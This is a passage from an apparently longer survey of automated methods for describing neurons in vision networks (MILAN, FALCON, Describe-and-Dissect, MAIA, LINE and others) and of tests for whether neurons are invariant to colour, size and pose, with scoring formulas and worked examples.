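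Such scores are a poor measure of whether the text is right, because people's own descriptions of the same neuron scored only 0.17 to 0.27 against each other on these classifiers. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, compared several methods on 103 neurons for which at least two of the three people had roughly agreed. The single word "depictions", given to every neuron, scored higher on average than any of the methods, because a bland description is moderately close to everything people write.

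MILAN's mistakes are easier to interpret. It labeled one neuron "noodle dishes", while people had described it as responding to yellow and green animals, food and instruments. It labeled a neuron that responds to sea life "similar color patterns", and another "athletes", although the highlighted regions showed the crowd. MILAN's descriptions also use only about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600 in the human descriptions.

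Automatic descriptions can still help narrow a search. In their audit of networks trained on blurred faces, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to find neurons whose descriptions mentioned faces, heads, noses, eyes or mouths, and then inspected those neurons by eye. They found 142 that respond to human faces, compared with 213 in the same kinds of network trained on unblurred pictures. The search would have missed any face neuron whose description mentioned none of these features.

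### Removing words with weakly activating pictures

The exemplars of a "wheel" neuron may all contain cars and roads as well, and MILAN's input doesn't show whether the neuron responds to the wheels, the cars or the roads. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced FALCON, a method that also uses pictures that resemble the exemplars but barely activate the neuron. FALCON describes neurons in a network's last layer before any classifier, and it doesn't need human descriptions of neurons.

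FALCON collects the ImageNet pictures that activate the neuron above a threshold and uses GradCAM to crop each one to the region that matters most. CLIP then finds the five closest captions for each crop in LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned web pictures. FALCON extracts the nouns, verbs and adjectives from these captions and gives each word $w$ a score:

$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{q\in T}\max_p\, C^{w}_{q,p}$$

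$T$ is the set of exemplars. $C^{w}_{q,p}$ is the CLIP similarity between exemplar $q$ and its caption $p$ if the caption contains the word, and 0 if it doesn't. If the best captions containing "wheel" have similarities of 0.30 and 0.27 for two exemplars, and a third exemplar has no such caption, the score is 0.19.

For a contrast picture, the neuron's activation must be below its average, and the rest of the layer must respond much as it does to the exemplars. FALCON finds captions for these pictures too and deletes their words from the list. For one neuron in SimCLR, a network trained without category names, the highest-scoring words were "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". "White" and "dog" also came up for the contrast pictures, and deleting them left a fair description of the komondor, a dog breed whose coat hangs in cords.

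Kalibhat and colleagues showed people pictures that activated a feature and pictures that didn't, and asked them to pick the description that fitted only the first set. Across 115 features, the participants chose FALCON's description 86.4% of the time, MILAN's 13.5% and Network Dissection's 0.1%. A large win for FALCON was to be expected, because only FALCON had used both sets to choose its words. The question is still a good one, since a label should tell a reader which pictures won't activate the neuron.

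FALCON leaves most neurons without a description because it requires more than ten strongly activating pictures, and only about 20% of the neurons had that many. Some of these neurons had pictures with no visible connection to each other, and Kalibhat and colleagues went on to describe groups of neurons instead. The deletion step can also remove useful words. The komondor neuron does respond to dogs, and keeping "dog" in its description would have helped a reader who didn't know the breed.

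### Trying out candidate phrases on generated images

A list of words doesn't show how the words are related. Describe-and-Dissect, a method by Bai and colleagues, generates short phrases and then tests them on the neuron. It needs no training because it uses only existing models.

The first step adds crops of the most active regions to the probing dataset, so that the exemplars can be whole pictures or crops, both of which are useful. For one early neuron, the crops suggested only "blue", while the whole pictures showed that the scenes were aquatic. For another, the crops were too small to caption correctly, but the whole pictures showed dogs.

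BLIP, an image captioner, then describes each exemplar. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model that is given the captions but not the pictures, writes five candidate phrases for what the captions have in common. The image generator Stable Diffusion then makes ten pictures for each candidate, and the method ranks all 50 by how strongly they activate the neuron. Each candidate's score is the average of the squares of its five best ranks, and lower is better. A phrase whose best five pictures rank 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 scores 21.2, while one whose best five rank 3, 5, 8, 9 and 10 scores 55.8.

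The winner is not always the phrase that activates the neuron most. The final score is

$$\text{score}_j=(N-\text{rank}_j)\cdot \text{sim}_j$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates, $\text{rank}_j$ is the candidate's place after the activation test, and $\text{sim}_j$ is the CLIP similarity between its generated pictures and the exemplars. With five candidates, first place is worth 4 and second place 3, so the second phrase wins if its pictures look more than a third more similar to the exemplars.

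The generated pictures give evidence about recall, which exemplars do not, because they show whether wheels in general activate the neuron. They also separate things that appear together by chance in the probing dataset, since a generator can draw a wheel without a road.

Bai and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. Crowd workers saw the ten pictures that most activated a neuron and rated four descriptions from 1 to 5.

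| Method | Rating, ResNet-50 | Chosen as best | Rating, ResNet-18 | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |

Like the raters of Network Dissection's labels, the workers saw only the pictures that activated each neuron most, so they couldn't credit a phrase for better recall. This probably explains why the test on generated images seemed to improve ratings so little. In a separate study of 200 neurons, the average rating was 3.84 for the first candidate phrase and 3.97 for the phrase that scored best on the test.

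The language model works from captions, so it can't describe what they leave out, such as contrast or position. It missed a pattern of lines that ran through pictures of nature, and its description of a neuron that seemed to respond to animal ears left out ears. The method is also slow, taking about 39 seconds per neuron on one graphics processor, or 18 days for a model with 40,000 neurons.

### An agent that designs its own experiments

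Describe-and-Dissect runs only one round of tests and doesn't generate more candidates if all five are wrong. MAIA, described in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024), can run more rounds. It is an agent, meaning a language model that can call other programs and use their results to decide what to do next. The model was GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures.

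MAIA receives a neuron's number and layer and a manual for a small set of tools. It writes Python programs that call these tools, reads the output, and revises its hypothesis until it can return a long description and a short label. One tool feeds pictures to the network and returns the neuron's activations, with the most active regions marked. Other tools fetch the 15 ImageNet pictures that activate the neuron most, generate new pictures from text, or edit existing ones as instructed.

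For a hypothetical neuron that responds to wheels, MAIA might fetch the exemplars, guess "wheels", and generate images of a plate and a clock to test whether the neuron responds to any disc. It could then replace a car's wheels with skids and check whether the activation falls. In the published runs, it compared a bow tie on a pet with one on a child, and added antelope horns to a horse. Such pictures are rare or missing in any collection of photographs.

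Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA describe 100 neurons in each of three networks: a ResNet-152, the vision transformer DINO, and CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder. In all three, its descriptions were better than MILAN's at predicting which new pictures would activate a neuron, and they were often as good as those of human experts who used the same tools. For artificial neurons built to detect a known concept, judges preferred its descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons. Removing either the exemplars or the ability to generate pictures made the descriptions worse.

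Switching to DALL-E 3, a better image generator, improved MAIA's results without any change to the agent. The older tools sometimes failed to follow instructions, especially instructions to remove something. If a bow tie stays in the picture after an edit meant to remove it, the neuron stays active, which can lead to the wrong conclusion that the bow tie didn't matter. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore instructed MAIA to have the bow tie replaced with a plain shirt instead of removed.

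They also found that MAIA needs supervision, because it tends to look for confirmation of its first guess and draw conclusions from a few pictures. Later systems have kept the basic design. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools, lets later experiments reuse earlier results, and can run on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs a version of MAIA on small local models, with a shortened manual and a limit of 25 rounds.

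### A search guided by the neuron's activation

An agent with many tools is hard to check because each run takes different steps. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) also uses repeated trials but follows fixed steps. It uses only a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B), an image generator (Stable Diffusion XL) and the neuron's activations.

It starts with a scoreboard of ten concepts: the five ImageNet categories that activate the neuron most and five random ones. In each of ten rounds, the language model reads the scoreboard and proposes one new concept of one to three words. The image generator makes five pictures $x_i$ of the concept $t$, and its score is the neuron's average activation on them:

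$$s_t=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}a(x_i)$$

The prompt includes examples of how to reason from scores. In one, soccer balls, ladybirds, dice and dalmatians score highly while a hammer and an envelope score poorly, and the right proposal is "polka dots". After the last round, the language model also tries to sum up the three best concepts in a broader one. LINE returns whichever concept has the highest score. For one neuron, early labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and "weightlifting" later scored higher. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower than "weightlifting".

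On average, 25% of neurons ended up with a label that the language model had proposed. The other 75% got one of the ImageNet category names that the search started with. LINE can also miss a concept when none of the starting categories is related to it, as happened with a feature that responds to graduation clothes.

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared methods on 100 neurons in each of six networks, four ResNets and two vision transformers. On CoSy, a benchmark that tests labels on generated pictures, LINE had an average AUC of 0.95, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.82 for INVERT and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. But LINE also chooses its labels by testing them on generated pictures, and it used the same image generator as the benchmark. With a different generator, LINE's scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

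The results were weaker in a test on real photographs. A vision-language model estimated how well each label fitted each photograph, and the researchers correlated these estimates with the neuron's activations. The average correlation was 0.047 for LINE, 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.024 for the other two methods, where 1 would be perfect. LINE scored highest, but even its labels accounted for little of the neurons' activity over a whole dataset.

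The same numbers are a reason to doubt one of the paper's conclusions. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute Describe-and-Dissect's poor benchmark results to its cropped pictures, which they think lead to overly broad labels such as "various perched creatures", and they question whether anyone should crop at all. Yet on both networks trained on scenes, Describe-and-Dissect had a higher correlation than LINE (0.064 against 0.051, and 0.057 against 0.036). A software bug also affected Describe-and-Dissect's results on the transformers. A broad label scores worse on a test that rewards high activation for every generated picture, but it may match the neuron's behaviour over ordinary photographs better than a narrow one.

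LINE's own score favours narrow labels, as INVERT's does, because it does not penalise the label "red bicycle wheels" for a neuron that fires on all wheels. Each score is also a noisy average over only five pictures, so the highest of about twenty will tend to be too high.

### Tidy stories and near misses

Language models in these pipelines have instructions to produce a label, so they produce one even where a person might say they can't see what the pictures have in common. The prompt in Describe-and-Dissect asks for a phrase of one to five words that covers "most, not necessarily all" of the similarities, so the model can leave out captions that don't fit, and the label won't show that it did. One of the prompt's two sample answers is "red-themed scenes", and the labels that Bai and colleagues published include "blue-themed scenes", "green-themed imagery" and "yellow-themed flora and patterns".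 The wording apparently comes from the prompt, though the colours may well be right.

More worryingly, in a network that classifies satellite images, Describe-and-Dissect gave labels mentioning "fishing" to 41.65% of the neurons in one layer. Removing all of these neurons didn't change the accuracy for any category. Most likely they were inactive on almost all images, so their "top" pictures were arbitrary, and the pipeline described whatever theme it found in those few pictures. It labeled another neuron with no clear pattern "patterned items". Testing the candidate labels on generated images doesn't prevent this, because the method picks the best of the five candidates even when all of them are bad.

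MAIA can partly guard against bias towards its own hypothesis by sending images to a new instance of the language model and prompting it to describe the highlighted regions. The new instance has no access to the earlier experiments or the hypothesis, but it tends to describe images in the same way as the original.

Contrast pictures help when a description fits the exemplars but names the wrong feature. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cartons. If its exemplars all show cats sitting in cartons, most captioners will write about the cats. For each exemplar, the paper therefore uses CLIP to find the most similar picture among those on which the neuron's activation is below average. In this example, that picture would show a cat without a carton.

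They use these near misses twice. First, a vision-language model sees a grid of exemplars beside a grid of near misses and describes what is present in the first and absent from the second. In the carton example, it suggests "cat in carton" and "carton". They then choose among the candidates by arithmetic on CLIP vectors. If $\phi^+$ is the vector of an exemplar and $\phi^-$ that of its near miss, both of length 1, the adjusted vector is

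$$v=\phi^+-\gamma\,\langle\phi^+,\phi^-\rangle\,\phi^-$$

The brackets denote the inner product, which measures how far the two vectors agree, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared part to subtract. Suppose CLIP's space had only two axes, "carton" and "cat". An exemplar at $(0.6,0.8)$ is closer to "cat". Its near miss is at $(0,1)$, and the inner product of the two is 0.8. With $\gamma=0.5$, the adjusted vector is $(0.6,0.8)-0.4\cdot(0,1)=(0.6,0.4)$, which is closer to "carton". With $\gamma=1$, it is $(0.6,0)$, which has no "cat" component. The method adds up the adjusted vectors of all exemplars, weighting those with higher activations more, and picks the candidate whose text vector best fits the sum.

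FALCON would have deleted the word "cat" altogether, whereas this method only lowers its score. The difference matters when the correct description shares some of its meaning with the concept being subtracted. In CLIP, the meanings of "wheel" and "car" overlap, so subtracting "car" completely would also remove part of "wheel". This is why $\gamma$ should usually be below 1.

Bouanani and colleagues applied the method to late layers of a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101, to features that sparse autoencoders had learned from CLIP, and to pictures of skin lesions. They report that its labels were more specific and more faithful than those from earlier methods, including for the skin lesions, where the relevant detail is often a subtle pattern in lesions that look much alike.

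Near misses can correct a description from "cat" to "carton", but they can't show that a neuron has no describable concept, because two grids of unrelated pictures always differ in some way and a fluent model will find a difference to describe.

### Which pictures the model should see

The designers of all these methods relied mostly on trial and error to choose details such as how many pictures to show and whether to use the ones that activate the neuron most strongly. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) varied these choices one at a time. They described features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, but the language model's task is the same. Their pictures were computer-generated faces, microscope images of tissue, and satellite images.

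They scored each label with a measure they call semantic label quality. GPT-4.1 reads the label and decides whether the concept is present in each of up to 200 new pictures, half of which activate the feature. The F1 score measures how well its answers match the activations, and guessing would give about 50%. To check the measure, they ran the pipeline on directions for facial attributes whose names they already knew. The pipeline's labels scored 85.2% and the true names 88.2%, so the score does reward correct labels. However, GPT-4.1 usually wrote the labels as well, so the same misunderstandings could affect both the labels and their scores.

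Going from one example picture to 24 raised the score from 48.2% to 60.9% for faces, and by smaller amounts for tissue and satellite images. The best layout depended on the type of image. Faces line up from picture to picture, so a grid makes them easy to compare. Combining the active face pictures in one grid and the inactive ones in another scored 59.9%, against 56.1% for separate pictures. For tissue and satellite images, separate pictures scored nearly two points higher than grids.

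For tissue and satellite images, sampling more widely from a feature's active range gave higher scores than using the most extreme pictures, a result that bears on nearly every method since Network Dissection. For tissue, pictures drawn at random from above the 40th percentile of the range scored 69.9%, against 63.6% for the most extreme ones. For satellite images, the best starting point was the 50th percentile, which scored 71.2% against 65.0%. One tissue feature seemed to stand for pale staining, and the pictures that activated it most were empty slides, which are pale but show nothing about staining. A high cut-off worked best only for the artificial faces, which contain few such oddities.

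Meissen and colleagues also compared sources of contrast pictures. The near misses in the table are real pictures close to what the feature's inactive counterpart should look like. The table shows the better of two variants for these. The generated pairs come from an image generator that changes only the concept in question.

| Contrast pictures | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
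| Random inactive pictures | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Real near misses | 59.7% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Generated pairs | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Random contrast pictures helped with faces and satellite images, but the small gain for tissue is within the noise. They helped far more with faces when a smaller model, Qwen3-VL, wrote the labels, raising the score from 52.9% to 66.9%. Generated pairs did better than random pictures only for faces, where a generator can add or remove a pair of glasses, and only when GPT-4.1 wrote the labels. With Qwen3-VL, random pictures did better. For "open water", it isn't clear what the matching picture without the concept would be.

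When GPT-4.1 wrote the labels, they were worse with real near misses than with no contrasting pictures, which seems to contradict Bouanani and colleagues. With Qwen3-VL, near misses did improve the labels for faces, to 59.0%, but much less than random pictures did. The two studies also differ in their pictures, in how they select near misses, and in how they score labels. Meissen and colleagues suggest that real pictures which differ only in the concept are rare. A cat without a carton is easy to find in a large and varied collection, but among tissue slides, the closest inactive picture may contain the same structure at slightly lower strength, and the model may then leave out the word it should have written.

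## Which neurons detect a concept whatever its colour, size and pose

The label "wheel" fits a neuron that fires on every wheel, but people would probably also give it to a neuron that fires only on dark wheels photographed from the side. Distinguishing these neurons requires tests that vary the wheel's colour, size or pose.

### The wheel, face and eye neurons in layer 87

Böhle and colleagues' 2022 paper on B-cos networks reports neurons that seem to detect a concept even when its appearance changes. Each neuron in these networks has an exact linear map from pixels to activation. In layer 87 of a DenseNet-121, neuron 739 responds to wheels, neuron 797 to faces and neuron 938 to eyes. According to the paper, such neurons represent concepts instead of simple, fixed patterns, and are "robust to changes in colour, size, and pose".

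The evidence for this is a figure and a footnote. For each of five neurons, the figure shows the seven images that activated it most. For these and the next 30 images, it also shows a drawing of the neuron's row of the linear map at the position where the neuron was most active. The researchers wrote the labels themselves. They report in the footnote that they inspected the first 100 images for each neuron, presumably the most activating ones, and found that the rows reliably showed the assigned concept.

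Seeing the wheel in the row is better evidence than exemplars alone. If the wheels also vary in colour and size, wheels of different colours and sizes can activate the neuron strongly.

However, the researchers selected all of these pictures because the neuron fired on them. The pictures apparently come from ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 pictures, so the researchers looked at the top 0.2%. They did not give a failure rate, vary one property while keeping the rest of the picture the same, or look for wheels that failed to activate neuron 739. The drawings also cover a window of only 72 by 72 pixels, which limits the range of sizes they can show.

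The published neurons are also not a random sample. The supplement shows 16 more from the 20 most highly activating neurons in layer 87, with concepts such as snouts, water and grass. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues drew B-cos channels at random, and these were much harder to interpret than an autoencoder's features.

The 2023 version of the work repeats the claim about colour, size and pose, but for directions instead of single neurons. A direction is the list of activations of all neurons in a layer at one position in a picture, scaled to length 1. The researchers kept directions that contributed strongly to the network's output. Their examples from layer 87 are bike wheels (feature 89), red bird beaks (feature 109) and faces with headgear (feature 123). Since each direction can mix many neurons, these results don't confirm the earlier claim about neuron 739. The label "red bird beaks" names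 a colour, so either this feature is not robust to changes in colour or the label is too narrow.

The 2022 paper also found several neurons that respond to watermarks. Böhle and colleagues inspected the 500 pictures that most strongly activated one of them, neuron 341. It consistently responded to text, whether part of the scene or laid over the picture, so "text" may be a better label than "watermark". The pictures came from only a fraction of ImageNet's categories, so text is a useful clue to the category. These results show that a neuron can respond reliably to something unrelated to the object in the picture, but they don't establish that the network relies on text as a clue.

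### How a good average hides a failing pose

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 pictures of wheels and many pictures without wheels. A tester sets the threshold of an imaginary wheel neuron so that it fires on 1% of the pictures without wheels, which is its false-alarm rate. The tester then counts the wheel pictures on which the neuron fires at that threshold. The table sorts the same 1,000 wheel pictures in three ways.

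| Property | Value | Pictures | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Black | 600 | 552 | 92% |
| Colour | Silver | 300 | 279 | 93% |
| Colour | Red | 100 | 89 | 89% |
| Size | Small | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| Size | Medium | 500 | 470 | 94% |
| Size | Large | 300 | 280 | 93% |
| Pose | From the side | 650 | 637 | 98% |
| Pose | At an angle | 300 | 279 | 93% |
| Pose | Edge-on | 50 | 4 | 8% |

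The neuron detects 92% of the wheels overall. Colour makes little difference, and the neuron detects small wheels only somewhat less often than larger ones. But it misses 46 of the 50 wheels seen edge-on, which hardly affects the overall rate because such pictures are rare. If all three poses counted equally, the rate would be 66%.

The 100 pictures with the highest activations would probably all show wheels in several colours and sizes, with few or none seen edge-on. Inspecting them would give much the same evidence as there is for neuron 739.

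The false-alarm rate must stay fixed because lowering the threshold raises every hit rate. With a low enough threshold, most edge-on wheels would count as activating the neuron, but lamp posts and door frames might too.

A collection of ordinary photographs may also have too few examples of some variations. This one has only 50 edge-on wheels, so the true hit rate for that pose could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. If colour, size and pose are independent, it has about one picture of a small red wheel seen edge-on. This is a good reason to draw, render or generate test pictures instead of collecting them.

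### Scores for selectivity and invariance

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, proposed a score that rewards a neuron for firing on altered versions of its best inputs but not for firing on everything. They set each neuron's threshold so that it fires on about 1% of random inputs. They then collect a set $Z$ of inputs that activate the neuron almost as much as possible, and make a set $T(z)$ of altered versions of each input $z$. If $f_i(x)$ is 1 when neuron $i$ fires on $x$ and 0 otherwise, the score is

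$$S_i=\frac{L_i}{G_i},\qquad L_i=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}\frac{1}{|T(z)|}\sum_{x\in T(z)}f_i(x)$$

$G_i$ is the share of random inputs on which the neuron fires, and $L_i$ is the share of altered inputs on which it fires. If $G_i=0.01$, a neuron that fires on 40% of the altered inputs scores 40. The maximum score at that $G_i$ is 100. A neuron that is always active has $L_i=G_i=1$ and scores only 1.

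The altered inputs came from striped patterns and from videos in which the camera or the object moved. In the video test, they were patches from the same place up to five frames (a twelfth of a second) earlier or later. Small one-layer networks, trained without category names, scored 25.88 on average without regularisation and 32.41 with the best settings, so the average neuron in the best network kept firing on about a third of the nearby frames. Adding layers raised the scores modestly for stacked autoencoders and substantially for convolutional deep belief networks.

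This score measures tolerance of small changes, because every test starts from a near-perfect input. A wheel neuron could score highly if it kept firing when a wheel seen from the side turned a few degrees, even if it never fired on a wheel seen edge-on.

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, compared viewpoints that are further apart. They scale a neuron's activations to lie between 0 and 1, then average them for every combination of category and viewpoint. The category with the highest average over all viewpoints is the neuron's preferred category. The selectivity score $S$ and the invariance score $I$ are

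$$S=\frac{\hat a-\bar a}{\hat a+\bar a},\qquad I=1-\Big(\max_j a_j-\min_j a_j\Big)$$

Here $\hat a$ is the average activation for the preferred category, $\bar a$ is the average for all other categories, and $a_j$ is the activation for the preferred category from viewpoint $j$. Suppose a neuron's activations for wheels are 0.9 from the side, 0.8 at an angle and 0.1 edge-on, and its average for other categories is 0.15. Its average for wheels is 0.6, so its selectivity is $S=0.45/0.75=0.6$, but its invariance is $I=1-0.8=0.2$. If its activation for wheels were 0.6 from all three viewpoints, its selectivity would be the same and its invariance would be 1.

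Neither score is enough by itself, since a neuron with the same output for every picture has perfect invariance and no selectivity. Madan and colleagues therefore combine the two in a specialisation score, $\sqrt{S\cdot I}$, which is about 0.35 for the first wheel neuron and 0.77 for the second. A neuron may instead be selective for viewpoint and invariant to category, in which case they swap the roles of category and viewpoint.

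The invariance score depends on the worst viewpoint, so a failure on a rare pose still lowers it. The same formula gives 0.96 for colour, 0.91 for size and 0.10 for pose when applied to the hit rates in the table above. But each $a_j$ is an average over many pictures, so a neuron that failed on red wheels from every viewpoint could still score high for viewpoint invariance.

To test whether these scores matter in practice, Madan and colleagues trained networks to name both the category and the viewpoint of an object, but withheld some combinations. One car model might appear only from the front, for example, and another only from the side. One dataset had 15,000 realistic rendered pictures of five car models, with varied colours, lighting and backgrounds. Networks recognised the withheld combinations better when they were trained on more of the other combinations, even with the same total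 number of pictures. Using separate networks for category and viewpoint also helped. Both improvements were correlated with higher specialisation scores. The correlation suggests, but doesn't prove, that a neuron's invariance depends on how varied the training pictures were, so a "wheel" neuron in one network may respond to wheels in poses that a similar neuron in another network doesn't respond to.

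Researchers have not settled on one score for invariance. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) notes that what "invariant" means for a model depends strongly on the context. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) proposes further measures for a network's internal activations. Researchers who claim invariance therefore need to state which changes they made to the images, how large the changes were, and whether the score is an average or a worst case.

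### Curve detectors and artificial drawings

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are among the most thoroughly tested single neurons. In one early layer, ten neurons respond to curves, each to a different range of orientations. In 2020, researchers drew artificial curves, varied their orientation and radius in small steps, and recorded the neurons' activations. They also varied the curves' colour and brightness and whether the shapes were filled in.

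The neurons kept responding when a curve's colour or brightness changed, and across a wide range of radii. They did not keep responding when its orientation changed greatly, which matches the tests with rotated images. The ten neurons together cover all orientations, but "curve" is too broad a description for any one of them. A description such as "curve that bulges upward, in any colour" would be more accurate.

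The drawings also exposed weaknesses that would have been hard to find in photographs. A corner partially activated a neuron when one of its sides lined up with the curve the neuron detects. For some curves, a barely visible change in orientation or radius shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so the neurons' tolerance of different radii has gaps.

For one of these neurons, a researcher also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. Nearly all the photographs that strongly activated the neuron showed curves. But strong activations are so rare that most curves in ImageNet apparently activate the neuron weakly or not at all. Labelling errors explain part of this, because faint curves are hard to see. So there is good evidence that the neuron tolerates changes in colour, but its recall on ordinary photographs is uncertain.

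Pose can also change the right description of a neuron. A neuron in the next layer first looked like a detector of upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Photographs suggested that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

### Searching for a neuron's invariances

Artificial drawings test only the changes that a researcher thinks of. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, instead had software search for pictures that differ as much as possible but all activate the same neuron. Starting from a batch of random noise images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the software adjusts the pixels to maximise

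$$\sum_i a(x_i)+\alpha\sum_i\log P(x_i)+\lambda\min_{i\neq j}d(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term is the neuron's total activation. The second measures how natural the pictures look, using a separate model of images. The third is the distance between the two most similar pictures in the batch, computed from the preceding layer's activations. Cadena and colleagues increased $\lambda$, the weight on variety, as far as possible while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum.

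Without the third term, which rewards variety, a search for the best picture can miss an invariance. Complex cells in the visual cortex, for example, respond to stripes of a certain width and orientation almost regardless of their phase, which is where the light and dark bands fall. In the researchers' model of such a cell, the activation stayed above 80% of its maximum for every phase but was slightly higher for one phase than for the others. Four of six searches without the variety term ended at the picture with that phase, wrongly suggesting that the cell responded to only one. With the term, the pictures were spread evenly over all phases.

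Cadena and colleagues applied the method to early layers of VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet. One neuron responded to a dark grid on a brighter background. It responded regardless of the position of the lines, the rotation of the grid or the colour of the background, but the spacing and colour of the lines mattered. Another neuron responded to a circular shape in the lower half of its window. It still responded when the shape changed colour and, to some extent, size, but not when it changed position. Calling either neuron "invariant" would omit the most useful information, which is what has to stay the same.

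Training accounts for much of this tolerance. For each of the 256 neurons in one layer, the search could at least double the distance between the two most similar pictures while losing no more than 10% of the activation. The pictures could vary far less for neurons in a copy of the network with random weights. The kind of invariance also depends on the network. Comparable layers of a ResNet-50 trained on the same task were much less tolerant of changes in phase.

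Unlike a test with drawings, the search can reveal an invariance that nobody expected. But it returns only pictures that activate the neuron, so it can't show how often the neuron fails.

### Colour, pose and body size in whole layers

To control how recognisable objects looked, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *What Do Deep CNNs Learn About Objects?*, rendered 3D computer models with different colours, textures and backgrounds. They fed the images to AlexNet, trained linear classifiers on the activations of its last hidden layer, and tested the classifiers on real photographs. If the layer responds the same way to cats with and without fur, a classifier trained on smooth grey cats should work as well as one trained on furry ones.

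Realistic colours and textures made little difference to detection. Average precision (a measure of detection quality) was 28.9% when both object and background had them, and 30.1% with plain grey objects on a white background. The best settings reached 31.2%. Shape mattered more, since halving the number of 3D models lowered average precision from 28.9% to 23.5%.

To test pose, Peng and colleagues used real photographs of 12 kinds of object that look different from the front and the side, such as horses. They removed either all the front views or all the side views from the training pictures, and the average precision fell by less than 2%. They conclude that the network is invariant to pose as well as to colour and texture. But the test photographs included both views, so the overall figure could hide a larger drop for the missing view, just as the wheel neuron's average hid the edge-on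 wheels.

The result also applies to the layer as a whole, not to individual neurons. A classifier can combine many neurons, so it could recognise a horse from both the front and the side by features visible in both views, such as its coat, legs and ears, even if no single neuron responded to whole horses in both poses.

The same limitation applies to the test of size in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021). A car's pedestrian detection software should recognise a leg whether the person is near or far. Schwalbe trained weighted combinations of all the neurons in a layer to mark legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in photographs, using layers from AlexNet, VGG16 and the object detector Mask R-CNN. Schwalbe sorted the photographs into three groups by the person's estimated height, which ranged from about a fifth of the picture's height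 to somewhat more than its full height.

Combinations trained on all sizes showed no clear bias towards any one group. Scores differed between groups, but Schwalbe attributes this to the overlap measure, which penalises errors on small objects more heavily. Training on a single group sometimes gave worse results even for that group. In the best layers, the weights for each group had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the weights for all sizes, though the weights for distant people differed most. Schwalbe concludes that the networks represent body parts mostly independently of size.

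A single weighted combination of neurons can still include one neuron for nearby legs and another for distant legs, so supporting the label of a particular "leg" neuron would require repeating the test on that neuron's own activations.

### Whether a robust network needs invariant neurons

If a network can recognise a wheel however it is turned, it may seem that some of its neurons must respond to wheels however they are turned. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, found that this doesn't follow. They measured a neuron's invariance by comparing its activation $a$ on a picture with its activation $a'$ on a transformed version of the same picture:

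$$h=1-\frac{|a-a'|}{a+a'}$$

If the activation falls from 0.8 to 0.6, $h$ is $1-0.2/1.4\approx0.86$. If it falls to 0, $h$ is 0. The neuron's score is the average of $h$ over the pictures on which it is active before or after the change. Including the other pictures would make a neuron that never responds to wheels seem perfectly invariant to their rotation. Unlike Goodfellow and colleagues' measure, this one uses moderate activations as well as the highest.

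Zaidi and colleagues tested 12 transformations, including changes in colour, blur, noise, narrowing, and rotation by 90 or 180 degrees. They trained an AlexNet on the faces of 388 people and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, though for ImageNet they used only blur, one filter and two kinds of noise. In each experiment, some categories appeared in training both with and without the transformation, while the others appeared only without it. They then tested the network on transformed pictures from both groups of categories.

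The networks could recognise transformed pictures of categories they had seen transformed, even when their neurons had little invariance. When only a few categories appeared transformed, the network apparently used the transformation itself as a clue to the category. For example, if only a few people's faces were blurred in training, a blurred face probably belonged to one of them. Indeed, the network often mistook other people's transformed faces for those of these few people.

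Recognising the other categories in transformed pictures was harder, and accuracy on them rose with the neurons' invariance. Success on rotated wheels is therefore weak evidence that a network has a rotation-invariant wheel neuron if its training data included rotated wheels. It would be better evidence if the network had been trained on other rotated objects but not on rotated wheels.

Training on a few recoloured categories was enough for high accuracy on the rest, while blurring and filtering required more categories. With rotation, accuracy on the other categories rose by only a few percentage points, even when many categories were rotated in training. The neurons' invariance followed a similar pattern. Zaidi and colleagues suggest that rotation is harder because it rearranges the parts of an object. This fits the results for curve detectors, which tolerate changes in colour but not in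 orientation, although some neurons, such as the grid neuron in VGG-19, do tolerate rotation. None of these tests turned objects in depth, which also hides parts of them, as when a wheel turns edge-on.

### Writing invariances into the description

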